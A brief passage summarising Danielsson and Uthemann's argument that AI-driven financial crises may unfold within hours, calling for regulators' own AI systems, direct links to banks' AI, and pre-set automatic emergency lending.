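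Danielsson and Uthemann argue that crises may unfold much faster once private institutions use AI, in minutes or hours instead of days, so authorities need their own AI systems and direct links to the banks' AI systems. They also suggest emergency lending that starts automatically under conditions set in advance, because committees may be too slow. Such lending would be a fallback for the whole financial system. Its designers would have to choose conditions that would trigger the lending even in an unfamiliar crisis, and provide enough money for many banks to borrow on the same day.
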